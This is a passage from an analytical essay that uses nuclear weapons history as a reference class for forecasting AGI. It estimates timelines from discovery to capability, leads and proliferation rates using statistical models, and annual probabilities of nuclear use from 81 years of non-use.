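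Grace points out that the usual comparison between AI and a nuclear chain reaction refers to a pile of uranium, which goes quickly from almost inert to highly reactive as someone adds more material. The jump in explosive power is a separate matter, which AI Impacts attributes mainly to nuclear reactions releasing much more energy than chemical ones. That sudden jump is therefore not evidence that an AI system would improve itself in a runaway process.

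The physics also helps explain when the money was spent. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that people could foresee a large leap, and that spending a little each year made no sense if only an enormous outlay could achieve it. AI developers have been able to sell weaker systems on the way to stronger ones, so they have not had the same reason to hold off spending until a single decision.

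### The argument for AI

The case for carrying the interval over to AI has four premises:

1. AI has had a discovery that plays the part of fission.
2. The discovery showed that AGI is feasible.
3. Governments or companies committed large resources once they understood this.
4. Such a commitment leads to success within a few years.

If all four hold, AGI should arrive within about seven years of the discovery, or about three years of the commitment.

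The path from discovery to feasibility was less direct than this summary suggests. The discovery of fission showed that uranium could release energy, but five months later Perrin still estimated that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Feasibility became clear only after further measurements and the British calculations. In AI, each advance has shown that machines can do certain tasks, and researchers still disagree about whether further advances of this kind will produce AGI.

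AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* supports the premise about commitment but overstates the case. It argues that nobody considered investing in nuclear weapons and then rejected the idea, and that people thought the bomb worth a significant share of GDP as soon as they took it seriously. But Germany considered a full programme in 1942 and turned it down, and the American government spent years on a committee that did very little.

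Measured in money, the commitment to AI is already larger than the commitment to the bomb was. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* uses spending of 0.4% of GDP to estimate how much computing power a national AI project could muster. That share of the American economy, which is roughly $30 trillion, is about $120 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, six times as much. But that money also pays for ordinary cloud computing and for serving existing AI customers, and it is divided among rivals who duplicate one another's work. It mostly buys chips and buildings, which are grind in Ord's terms. If AGI still needs an insight that nobody has had, more data centres may not bring it much closer.

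Others expect the real commitment to come from government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the "IV. The Project" section of *Situational Awareness* that people in Washington would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. If such a project began in either year and took as long as the American bomb did after Groves's appointment, it would finish between late 2028 and late 2030.

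That calculation assumes that commitment brings success, but large programmes often disappoint. Stine compares the Manhattan Project with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. In 2008 dollars, the energy programmes cost $118 billion over 35 years and the bomb cost $22 billion. Observers have generally judged the energy programmes less successful. Stine thinks an important difference was the goal. The Manhattan Project had to build one weapon for one customer, the government, whatever it cost. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to compete in the market. AI companies also have to please paying customers, and they do not agree on exactly what they are trying to build.

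### Looking for AI's fission

At least three advances in AI could each correspond to the idea of a chain reaction, to fission or to the MAUD report's finding that the bomb was feasible. In September 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a large language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. The table adds the matching interval to each starting date.

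| AI starting point | If it matches Szilard's idea | If it matches fission | If it matches the MAUD report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | July 2024 | April 2019 | September 2016 |
| Transformer, June 2017 | April 2029 | January 2024 | June 2021 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | March 2032 | December 2026 | May 2024 |

The dates run from 2016 to 2032, a span longer than any of the nuclear intervals used to calculate them. By October 2026, six of the nine dates had passed, while most experts were still forecasting AGI as a future event. A forecaster could discard those six, but would then be choosing the starting point based on the date it produces.

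None of the candidates closely resembles fission. Physicists in several countries saw within weeks what fission might mean, and governments had secret programmes within months. Google's researchers presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate text, and its importance became clear over several years. Progress in AI has also come from faster chips, more data and many smaller improvements in method, so AI may have no single discovery comparable to fission.

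Alternatively, the decisive discovery for AGI may not have happened yet. If AGI arrives in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert date, and follows that discovery as quickly as the Trinity test followed the discovery of fission, the decisive discovery will come in about 2043.

### Where the clock would stop

People who watched the Trinity test could tell at once that the bomb had worked. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there will be no such moment for AGI, and they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy". People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, they argue, but those effects depend on how people deploy a system and what they allow it to do. Nobody can observe the effects on the day of release, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. The blogger natlikethat reports in *Why there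 is no AGI* that Microsoft and OpenAI removed a clause from their contract in April 2026 that had depended on OpenAI's board declaring AGI, and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing a test in advance, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its definition, but the end point then depends heavily on the test. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, observes that one person may use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, while another means AI that could run civilisation without humans. Counting from GPT-3 to the release of o3 in 2025, the first person would say that AGI took five years, which is less than the time from fission to the bomb. On the institute's definition and its median date, it would take thirty.

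## How long the first possessor led and how fast the bomb spread

After the Trinity test, 49 months passed before a second country exploded a nuclear weapon. Eighty-one years after Trinity, nine countries have the bomb. The lead is about 49 months under any reasonable definition of having the bomb, but the number of countries can be eight, ten or around forty depending on the definition.

### Three ways to date acquisition

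The usual marker of when a country got the bomb is its first nuclear test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to keep more countries from getting the bomb, and it reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (2010), the political scientist Jacques Hymans defends this marker because a test is public and an explosion of several kilotons is hard to dispute.

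Since the early 1990s, many officials have counted a country as having the bomb once it holds a significant quantity of fissile material, roughly enough for one weapon. The reasoning comes from the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that a government able to assemble a weapon within days or hours already has one for practical purposes, because nobody else would have time to react. Mohamed ElBaradei, when he ran the IAEA, called such countries "virtual" nuclear weapon states.

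Hymans thinks this measure failed badly in North Korea. American intelligence judged in 1993 that the country probably had one or two weapons, because analysts believed it had enough plutonium to make them. In 2008 North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of technical records, which reportedly showed that it had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. Its first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, less than any other country's first test. Outsiders had overestimated both how much plutonium North Korea had and how easily it could turn plutonium into a bomb.

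Another definition counts any country with a device that would work, tested or not. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had never had a full test. This definition comes closest to what a threatened neighbour cares about, but outsiders can rarely check whether a country meets it.

The three definitions agree on the first five nuclear powers to within a year or so. After that they diverge:

- **Israel** has never acknowledged a test. Hymans dates its operational weapons to 1973, or perhaps 1967. Others use 22 September 1979, when an American satellite called Vela recorded a flash that many experts attribute to an Israeli test.
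- **India** exploded a device in May 1974 but called it peaceful, and its yield was perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons. India tested again in 1998 and then needed at least another year before it could credibly claim a usable force.
- **South Africa** built weapons without testing one, then dismantled them around 1990. By first test it never had the bomb.
- **Pakistan** probably had untested weapons by about 1990, eight years before its first test.
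- **Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan** had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. None of the three had run a weapons project, but counting warheads by location would add three nuclear states in a single month.

In this table, the lead time is the time from Trinity to each country's first test. The project times come from a chart in Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. They end with a test, except for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, where they end with a working weapon.

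| Country | First test | Lead time | Working weapon, if the date differs | Project time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | – | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | – | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7 years 3 months | – | 6 years |
| France | February 1960 | 14 years 7 months | – | 6 years |
| China | October 1964 | 19 years 3 months | – | 9 years |
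| India | May 1974 | 28 years 10 months | About 1999 | 10 years |
| Israel | Possibly September 1979 | 34 years 2 months | 1967 to 1973 | 15 years |
| South Africa | None | – | About 1979 | 5 years |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52 years 10 months | About 1990 | 18 years |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 years 3 months | 2009 or later | 29 years |

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons, and ten have had a working one at some point. Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* cites an estimate that in 2003 another 32 countries, beyond those already armed, had enough fissile material for a bomb. Almost none of them has built a weapon, so including them in a forecast would measure the spread of nuclear industry more than the spread of nuclear weapons.

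### The rate of spread

If the 1979 flash counts as Israel's first test, eight countries have followed the United States in a little over 81 years, or about one every ten years. Four did so in the 25 years before the NPT took effect, about one every six years, and four in the nearly 57 years since, about one every fourteen years.

Chance could easily have produced this apparent slowdown. If the rate had never changed, at least four of the eight followers would have arrived before the treaty about 20% of the time. Dating Israel to 1967 puts five countries before the treaty and three after it, and the chance of at least five arriving before it is about 6%. The evidence for a slowdown therefore depends a good deal on what Israel did and when, and Israel has never acknowledged having a nuclear weapons programme.

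No country has joined the nuclear powers since 2006, though Iran is hard to classify. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. In November 2026, IAEA inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran has also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

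Iran has not tested a weapon, and there is no public evidence that it has a working one. But before the first strikes, it already had more than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kg of uranium-235. Its stockpile, enriched to up to 60%, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran can recover the material and enrich it further.

Iran may also leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of parliament have debated withdrawal. A senior lawmaker quoted in TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* said that parliament would act quickly once the state decided to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

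### Two models of the trend

Spencer Graves's model, which Wikiversity describes, treats first tests as random events. The number of new nuclear states in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, with an average of λ per year. Graves compares a version in which λ never changes with one in which it rises or falls steadily:

log λ = a + b × (years since Trinity)

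A negative b means that the spread is slowing. Graves's estimate of b was negative, but its p-value was 0.21, meaning that a constant rate would produce a trend at least this strong about a fifth of the time. He averaged the versions, weighting each by how well it fitted, with a penalty for the extra parameter. The constant-rate version received 79% of the weight.

He then ran 5,000 simulations from 2020 to 2093. The median simulation ended with about 16 nuclear states, and 94% of simulations ended with at least one more than today. When he also allowed the trend to curve, the median fell to between 14 and 15 states and the chance of at least one more fell to 73%. Both versions used the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the trend shapes he allowed. The simpler version also gave a 40% chance of a new nuclear state by 2025. None appeared, but this is only weak evidence against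 the model, which gave that outcome a 60% chance.

A physicist at the University of Colorado took a different approach in a talk to the American Physical Society. Peterson, in *Is there a “theory” for nuclear proliferation?*, assumes that resistance to new members grows with the size of the club. If n is the number of nuclear states and t the years since 1945, then

dn/dt = k / n

where k is a constant. Starting from one state in 1945, the solution is n² = 1 + 2kt, so the number of states grows roughly with the square root of time. Peterson reports an excellent fit to all nine countries from a single parameter.

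Fitting the curve to North Korea's test, when n was 9 and t was 61.2 years, roughly reproduces it. This gives 2k = 80 / 61.2, or about 1.31. Setting n to 10 then gives t = 99 / 1.31, or about 76 years, which predicts a tenth nuclear state in 2021. That prediction is already off by five years, but this is a small miss given that the gaps between successive first tests have ranged from three years to almost nineteen.

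Graves concludes from the dates that the bomb will probably keep spreading, while Peterson takes them as a sign that efforts to stop it have worked. Yet their forecasts are close: the square-root curve reaches about 14 states in 2093, near the lower of Graves's two medians. It could therefore take most of the century to find out which model is better. A good fit is also weak evidence about causes, because any process that slowed by about the right amount would fit nine points, whether or not resistance to new members contributed to the slowdown.

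Even if the rate was constant, eight followers are too few to estimate it precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one new state every 5 years to one every 24. The true range is probably wider, because the Poisson model treats countries' decisions as independent, and they were not. The Soviet Union was responding to the United States, China had faced American nuclear threats, India had lost a war to China, and Pakistan had lost one to India. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Blanc, 2008) surveyed the nuclear capabilities of 52 countries and found that pressure to build the bomb came in regional waves, each set off by a few countries. A single decision by Iran could lead to several new nuclear states or none.

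### Why later projects took longer

The rate at which countries acquire the bomb depends on how many try and on how often and how quickly they succeed. Hymans isolates the second factor by looking only at the 17 projects in which a government had clearly decided to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Libya gave up after 33 years, Yugoslavia after 13, Brazil after 12, Iraq after 9, South Korea after 8 and Syria after 6. Iran's project was still unresolved.

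Averaging only the successful projects understates the change because it leaves out the years spent on failed ones. By the chart's figures, the early projects took a total of 53 years and produced seven successes, or one per 7.6 years of work. The later projects had taken 159 years by 2011 and produced three successes, or one per 53 years. The hazard rate, meaning successes per year of work, had fallen by a factor of seven.

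This is stronger evidence of a slowdown than the dates of first tests. If starting early made no difference, there would be about a 0.6% chance that all seven early projects were among the ten successes. That figure depends on which projects are counted. The list omits the wartime German and Japanese programmes, neither of which had anything like full government backing. Including them as failures raises the chance of so lopsided a result to about 5%. The choice between counting tests and counting working weapons matters less here. A strict count of tests makes the later projects look even worse, because South Africa never succeeds and Pakistan takes 26 years.

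The slowdown is odd because the technology became easier. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even countries without much industry would find it easy to build a bomb. Most countries that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor, a technology the Americans, Soviets and British had to invent. Hymans argues that the main difficulty is now management. Nuclear projects need large numbers of scientists to do painstaking work for years. Scientists do this well when their leaders leave technical decisions to them, but dictators who can interfere usually do.

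Iraq is the main example in Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. Saddam Hussein's government spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade, treated its scientists with suspicion, and produced no highly enriched uranium. China was poor, isolated and ruled by Mao, but it tested a bomb in nine years, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected his experts from politics. This may be right, but it shows a weakness in using management to explain results. Once a project has succeeded or failed, it is easy to find good or bad management to match, and to treat a dictatorship that succeeds as an exception.

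NPT inspections might also explain why projects slowed, but Hymans points out that inspections were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began. Inspectors missed Iraq's enormous secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Security guarantees help explain why some countries stopped. South Korea, for example, relied on American protection and had a great deal to lose by continuing. But no comparable guarantee restrained Libya, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, so guarantees can't account for most of the delays.

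Control of materials is a more serious rival to the management theory. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist quoted in McClatchy News' *How difficult is building a nuclear weapon?* (2025), says that since the 1970s other countries have made it steadily harder to buy the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. That timing fits the slowdown. These restrictions may also help explain Iraq's difficulties. Hymans himself mentions that Iraq depended on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers, and a country that can't buy openly has little choice but to use them. Attacks have also set projects back, including the Israeli strike that destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007.

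Treaties and guarantees may also have changed which countries tried to build a bomb. If they persuaded rich, well-run countries such as Germany and Japan not to, the countries still trying would have been less capable on average, and projects would have slowed even if nothing else had changed. Seventeen cases are too few to separate these causes, but management probably explains part of the pattern, and export controls probably explain more of it than Hymans allows.

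### What spying did to the American lead

The Soviet Union got the bomb only four years after the United States, partly because its spies collected an estimated 10,000 typewritten pages about the Western bomb programmes. According to Ord, historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviets one to two years, so without it the American lead would have been about five or six years.

The secrets leaked quickly despite great efforts to keep them. The Soviet government had a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. By March 1943 it knew that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the implosion design. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

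Some secrets leaked without spies. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official account of the project. It removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second release, but the Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb was possible, and Stalin's government immediately expanded its programme.

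Yet the Soviet Union took nearly four years to test a bomb after receiving the implosion design from Fuchs, because it still needed tons of uranium and a reactor. The Americans and British had bought up about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Uranium captured in Germany let the Soviets start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier than they otherwise could have. The 49 months between the first American and Soviet tests therefore mostly reflect the time it took to get materials and build plants.

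Once the Soviets had those plants, they followed the United States much more closely. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a partial version in 1953 and a true one in 1955. By Ord's dates, the first Soviet intercontinental missile came one year after the American one. A later follower could also overtake an earlier one. China tested its first fission bomb four years after France but its first hydrogen bomb a year before France.

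### Leads in AI

The leading AI developers resemble the superpowers of the 1950s more than the Soviet Union of 1945, because they already have data centres, trained staff and earlier models to build on. The gap of one to three years between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs is therefore a better comparison than the 49 months between their first atomic bombs.

Even that is longer than recent gaps in AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at seven months, a seventh of the first American nuclear lead. That figure compares competitors that both keep improving, so it is also useful to measure how long a rival took to match one particular model. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024 and released the full version that December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it described as performing on a par with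 o1. OpenAI's lead was four months counting from the preview, or less than seven weeks counting from the full release.

As with nuclear tests and fissile material, forecasters could disagree about which event marks a country's acquisition of AGI. They could choose a public demonstration, a working system that the country keeps secret, or the day it has enough chips to train one. Counting chips would probably repeat the mistake that American intelligence made about North Korean plutonium. Iraq spent a billion dollars without getting a bomb, which also suggests that some governments will buy very large data centres and never produce a leading model.

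Both of these AI gaps involve products that competitors could use and study. A company that kept AGI for its own use would give competitors less to learn from, so its lead might be longer. But if key ideas leak as quickly as Ord expects, secrecy alone would gain it no more than about two years.

### Chips, fissile material and copied models

Governments that want to slow the spread of advanced AI mostly try to control chips. Like fissile material, chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, and only a few companies can produce the most advanced ones. Chip factories resemble enrichment plants more closely than chips resemble fissile material. A country that can't build such a factory has to buy from someone who can, much as Iraq had to look abroad for enrichment equipment.

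But physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips needed for a given level of performance. An unusual order for fissile material is also easy to notice because there are few legitimate buyers, whereas a smuggler of AI chips can hide among the many ordinary businesses that buy them in huge numbers. Even the attempt to corner uranium only slowed the Soviets for a while, and Ord notes that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control the supply permanently.

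Export controls on chips could lengthen the lead in AI, but the lead over DeepSeek was short even though American restrictions were already in force when it released R1. Unless governments restrict chips much more effectively than they have so far, 49 months looks more like an upper limit than a best guess for how long the next company or country will need before it can train its own AGI.

The comparison is even weaker once a model exists. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. Soviet spies stole instructions for making a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants and make the plutonium. A thief who steals weights has the finished model, and the owner still has it too. Running the model takes chips, but far fewer than training it did.

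Developers sometimes publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, and thousands of people can then get the model on the same day. A rate based on one new nuclear state every ten years doesn't apply to models released this way. The nuclear figures are relevant only to countries and companies that have to build a frontier model themselves, and the failed nuclear projects Hymans studied are also most instructive for those cases.

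Ukraine's position in 1991 may be a better guide to the spread of advanced AI than any of the nuclear test dates. Ukraine had some of the world's most powerful weapons on its soil, but another government held the codes. Similarly, a country that hosts a foreign company's data centre has the chips and perhaps the weights inside its borders, but the company decides who may use them. Whether that country has acquired advanced AI depends on whether it could seize the system and keep it running.

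## What eighty years without nuclear use imply

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Forecasters who want an annual probability of nuclear war often start from those 81 years. Their estimates can range from zero to almost 4%, depending on how they treat 1945 and which formula they use.

### What counts as use

Non-use means that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon against an enemy since Nagasaki. The more than 2,000 tests that nuclear-armed countries have carried out do not count as use. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald defines use as dropping or launching a nuclear weapon for any purpose except testing. Her definition would also include a nuclear missile that failed to explode after launch. So far the two definitions give the same count.

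Both leave out most of what governments do with nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 weapons, and armed forces had detailed plans for firing them. American and Soviet leaders made nuclear threats fairly often in the 1940s and 1950s, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) points out that Vladimir Putin has made them since invading Ukraine in 2022. A forecaster who counted threats or deployments as use would find hardly any years without it.

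### Whether 1945 belongs in the record

Luisa Rodriguez, writing for Rethink Priorities (2019), began with an annual probability of about 1.4%, based on one nuclear war in the 74 years since the bomb was invented. Counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately would not change the annual probability, because both bombings happened in the same year.

Rodriguez put little trust in the figure, mainly because in 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb and had no nuclear retaliation to fear. She also cited Seth Baum and colleagues, who note that the leaders, the number of nuclear states and the relations between them have all changed since. These are good reasons to leave 1945 out when estimating the chance that one nuclear power attacks another, but weaker ones when estimating the chance that a nuclear power attacks a country without the bomb, because the attacker still has much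 less to fear.

A forecaster who leaves out 1945 needs another starting date, preferably one chosen for an independent reason, because starting just after the last event guarantees a count of zero. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts in 1955, when he thinks mutual deterrence began. This removes ten years without nuclear use from the record, which matters much less than whether 1945 is included.

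### Getting a rate from zero events

Statisticians have several ways to estimate the annual probability of nuclear use from 81 years without any. These are more sensible than dividing zero uses by 81 years, which gives a probability of zero and would mean that nuclear war cannot happen.

The oldest comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. His rule of succession assumes that, before any evidence comes in, every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the event then happens in s years out of n, the estimate for the next year is

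(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This has the same effect as adding one imaginary year with nuclear use and one without. For no uses in 81 years, it gives an annual probability of 1/83, or about 1.2%.

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys saw a problem with calling every probability equally likely. Someone who spreads belief evenly over probabilities does not spread it evenly over odds, so the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. He proposed a starting assumption, now called the Jeffreys prior, that leads to the same conclusions on any scale. It puts more initial weight on values close to 0 and 1, and the estimate becomes

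(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

That adds only half an imaginary year of each kind and gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

A forecaster can also ask how high the annual probability could be before 81 quiet years became very surprising. If "very surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05

This gives p = 3.6%, known as the 95% upper bound. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years without nuclear use and here gives 3.7%. The bound is a limit, not a best guess. The chance that the true figure is below it is not necessarily 95%, because that depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

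| Evidence counted | Method | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| One war in 74 years | Events divided by years | 1.4% |
| One year with use, 1945 to 2026 | Jeffreys | 1.8% |
| One year with use, 1945 to 2026 | Laplace | 2.4% |
| No use in 81 years | Events divided by years | 0 |
| No use in 81 years | Jeffreys | 0.6% |
| No use in 81 years | Laplace | 1.2% |
| No use in 81 years | 95% upper bound | 3.6% |

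Laplace's 1.2% is close to Rodriguez's 1.4% but doesn't independently confirm it, because Laplace's rule adds an imaginary year of use that takes the place of 1945. The gap between Laplace and Jeffreys is more worrying because it comes entirely from their prior assumptions, which still affect the estimate after eighty-one years of data.

These estimates average over many possible rates, so they give a lower risk over long periods than a single fixed rate would. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance of at least one use in the next 81 years is about 50%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 1.2% a year.

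### Which beliefs survive

Instead of looking for a single estimate, a forecaster can take a possible annual probability and work out how likely it made the record.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one use in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 14% |
| 1% | 44% | 26% |
| 2% | 19% | 45% |
| 3% | 8% | 60% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 79% |

An average risk of 5% a year is very hard to reconcile with 81 years without nuclear use. Tannenwald quotes the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow as saying in 1960 that it was a "certainty" that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. That view is also very hard to reconcile with the record, since even a 99% chance over ten years implies an annual probability of about 37%. An annual risk of 2% is still possible, though it would mean the world has been fairly lucky.

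Below that, the 81-year record does very little to settle whether nuclear war is unlikely or extremely unlikely, though it is good evidence against the view that war was almost inevitable. Someone who once thought annual rates of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour 0.1% by about two to one. Raising those odds to twenty to one would take roughly 330 years without nuclear use. The difference matters because a 0.1% rate implies a 3% chance of nuclear use within 30 years, while a 1% rate implies a 26% chance.

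This reasoning treats a year without nuclear use as ordinary evidence. Some philosophers dispute this, arguing that the worst wars would leave no one alive to observe them.

### The trouble with a constant rate

The calculations so far assume that every year carried the same risk. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. The risk in that month would then have been about eighty times the monthly average.

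According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019), President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at no more than one in a hundred. At a steady risk of 1% a year, Bundy's figure equals at most one year of risk, and Kennedy's equals between 40 and 69 years. If Kennedy was right and war would have meant nuclear war, the average risk since 1945 would be between 0.5% and 0.9% a year, even if there had been no risk in any other year.

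Hellman uses a constant rate anyway, because nobody knows when the next such crisis will come. That is reasonable for a forecast covering many decades, provided that crises like the one in 1962 are about as likely now as they were then. But if most of the risk comes from a few severe crises, we have only those few observations rather than 81 separate years, so the evidence is much weaker than the formulas imply.

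Others think the danger has fallen. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous* says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. The record since 1945 cannot confirm this, because it contains no uses before or after the Cuban missile crisis. Under Laplace's rule, a forecaster who agrees with Cato and drops the years up to 1962 as unrepresentative perversely gets a higher estimate, 1.5%, because fewer years without use remain.

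The number of countries with the bomb has changed too. Counting from each country's first test (and from 1979 for Israel), they have had it for a combined total of about 509 years, an average of about six countries at a time. Laplace's rule then gives a 0.2% chance of use a year for each country and about 1.7% for today's nine together. This treats all nine as equally likely to use the bomb, but superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought North Korea 35 times as likely as Britain to be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030.

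### Four explanations for non-use

Whether the past rate will continue depends on what produced it. The usual explanation is deterrence, which fits relations between nuclear-armed rivals well but is less convincing where the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald points out that the United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, that Britain did not use it in the Falklands War of 1982, and that the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using it. American nuclear weapons also did not stop China, which had none at the time, from attacking American forces in Korea.

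Supporters of deterrence can reply that leaders also worry about retaliation from an enemy's nuclear-armed ally, or about encouraging others to use the bomb later. Goddard and Larkin call the fear of setting a precedent a kind of self-deterrence. That fear may well be real, but it is close to a concern about norms, and it weakens the claim that retaliation alone explains eighty years without nuclear use.

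Tannenwald's own explanation is a moral taboo. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she defines it as a shared belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first, and distinguishes this belief from the mere fact that nobody has used them since 1945. The taboo did not exist from the beginning. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior American military officer, predicted that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as they could get them. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the change to protest movements and countries without the bomb, which kept up pressure despite American opposition. She does not claim that the taboo explains everything, and she accepts that luck played a part.

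The evidence from surveys is mixed. In *Atomic Aversion*, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about hypothetical attacks and found only a weak aversion to nuclear use. People's answers depended mostly on whether the weapon would work. But Goddard and Larkin report that when Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the experiment with extra questions about norms and law, they found that rules against attacking civilians influenced people considerably. Neither result is strong evidence of how presidents and generals, who would make the decision, would act.

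T. V. Paul, also a political scientist, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word and attributes non-use to a more modest tradition of restraint. In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), he argues that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have written plans for using their weapons and have considered using them in several crises. His book *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* argues that leaders hold back because they expect using the bomb to do terrible damage to their country's reputation, and that each decision to hold back makes the next one easier. Paul's account fits the existence of war plans better than a strict taboo does, but it is less reassuring, because he thinks governments could abandon the tradition if they were desperate enough. He already saw it weakening in 2010, as the United States, Russia, Britain and France widened the circumstances in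 which they might use nuclear weapons.

Luck is the remaining explanation. Weiner (2023) contrasts the common belief that deterrence "fails safe", because calm people and technical safeguards prevent disaster, with Benoît Pelopidas's view that the world was lucky. How much luck this required depends on the true risk. The chance of getting through 81 years without nuclear use is about 44% if the annual risk is 1%, but less than 2% if it is 5%.

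Researchers struggle to separate these causes because they are trying to explain something that did not happen. Tannenwald notes that the major powers also mostly avoided conventional war with one another over the same period. Perhaps, as the political scientist John Mueller has argued, they lost interest in large wars for other reasons and the bomb mattered less than people think.

The explanations make different predictions, especially about newer weapons that are smaller and more accurate. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with older warheads but perhaps as few as 700 with precise ones. Such weapons might tempt leaders to use them because they do less damage, but they might also make leaders more cautious because a threat to use them is easier to believe.

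| Explanation | Crisis between two nuclear powers | War against a country that cannot retaliate | Small, accurate weapons become common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No use while both sides can strike back | Use is possible | Could go either way |
| Moral taboo | No use | No use | Makes no difference |
| Tradition of restraint | No use unless a country is desperate | Use is unlikely, because of the cost to reputation | Use becomes more likely if leaders expect less blame |
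| Luck | Use sooner or later, if such crises continue | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

These explanations also imply different trends in risk. If a taboo or tradition of non-use grows stronger with age, the risk falls a little with each year without use, and an average over the whole record is too high for the coming decades. If luck explains most of the record, the risk has not fallen. Deterrence and a tradition of restraint together probably explain more of the record than either does alone, but people who agree on that could still reasonably disagree about whether the risk will rise or fall.

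### Is there an AI equivalent?

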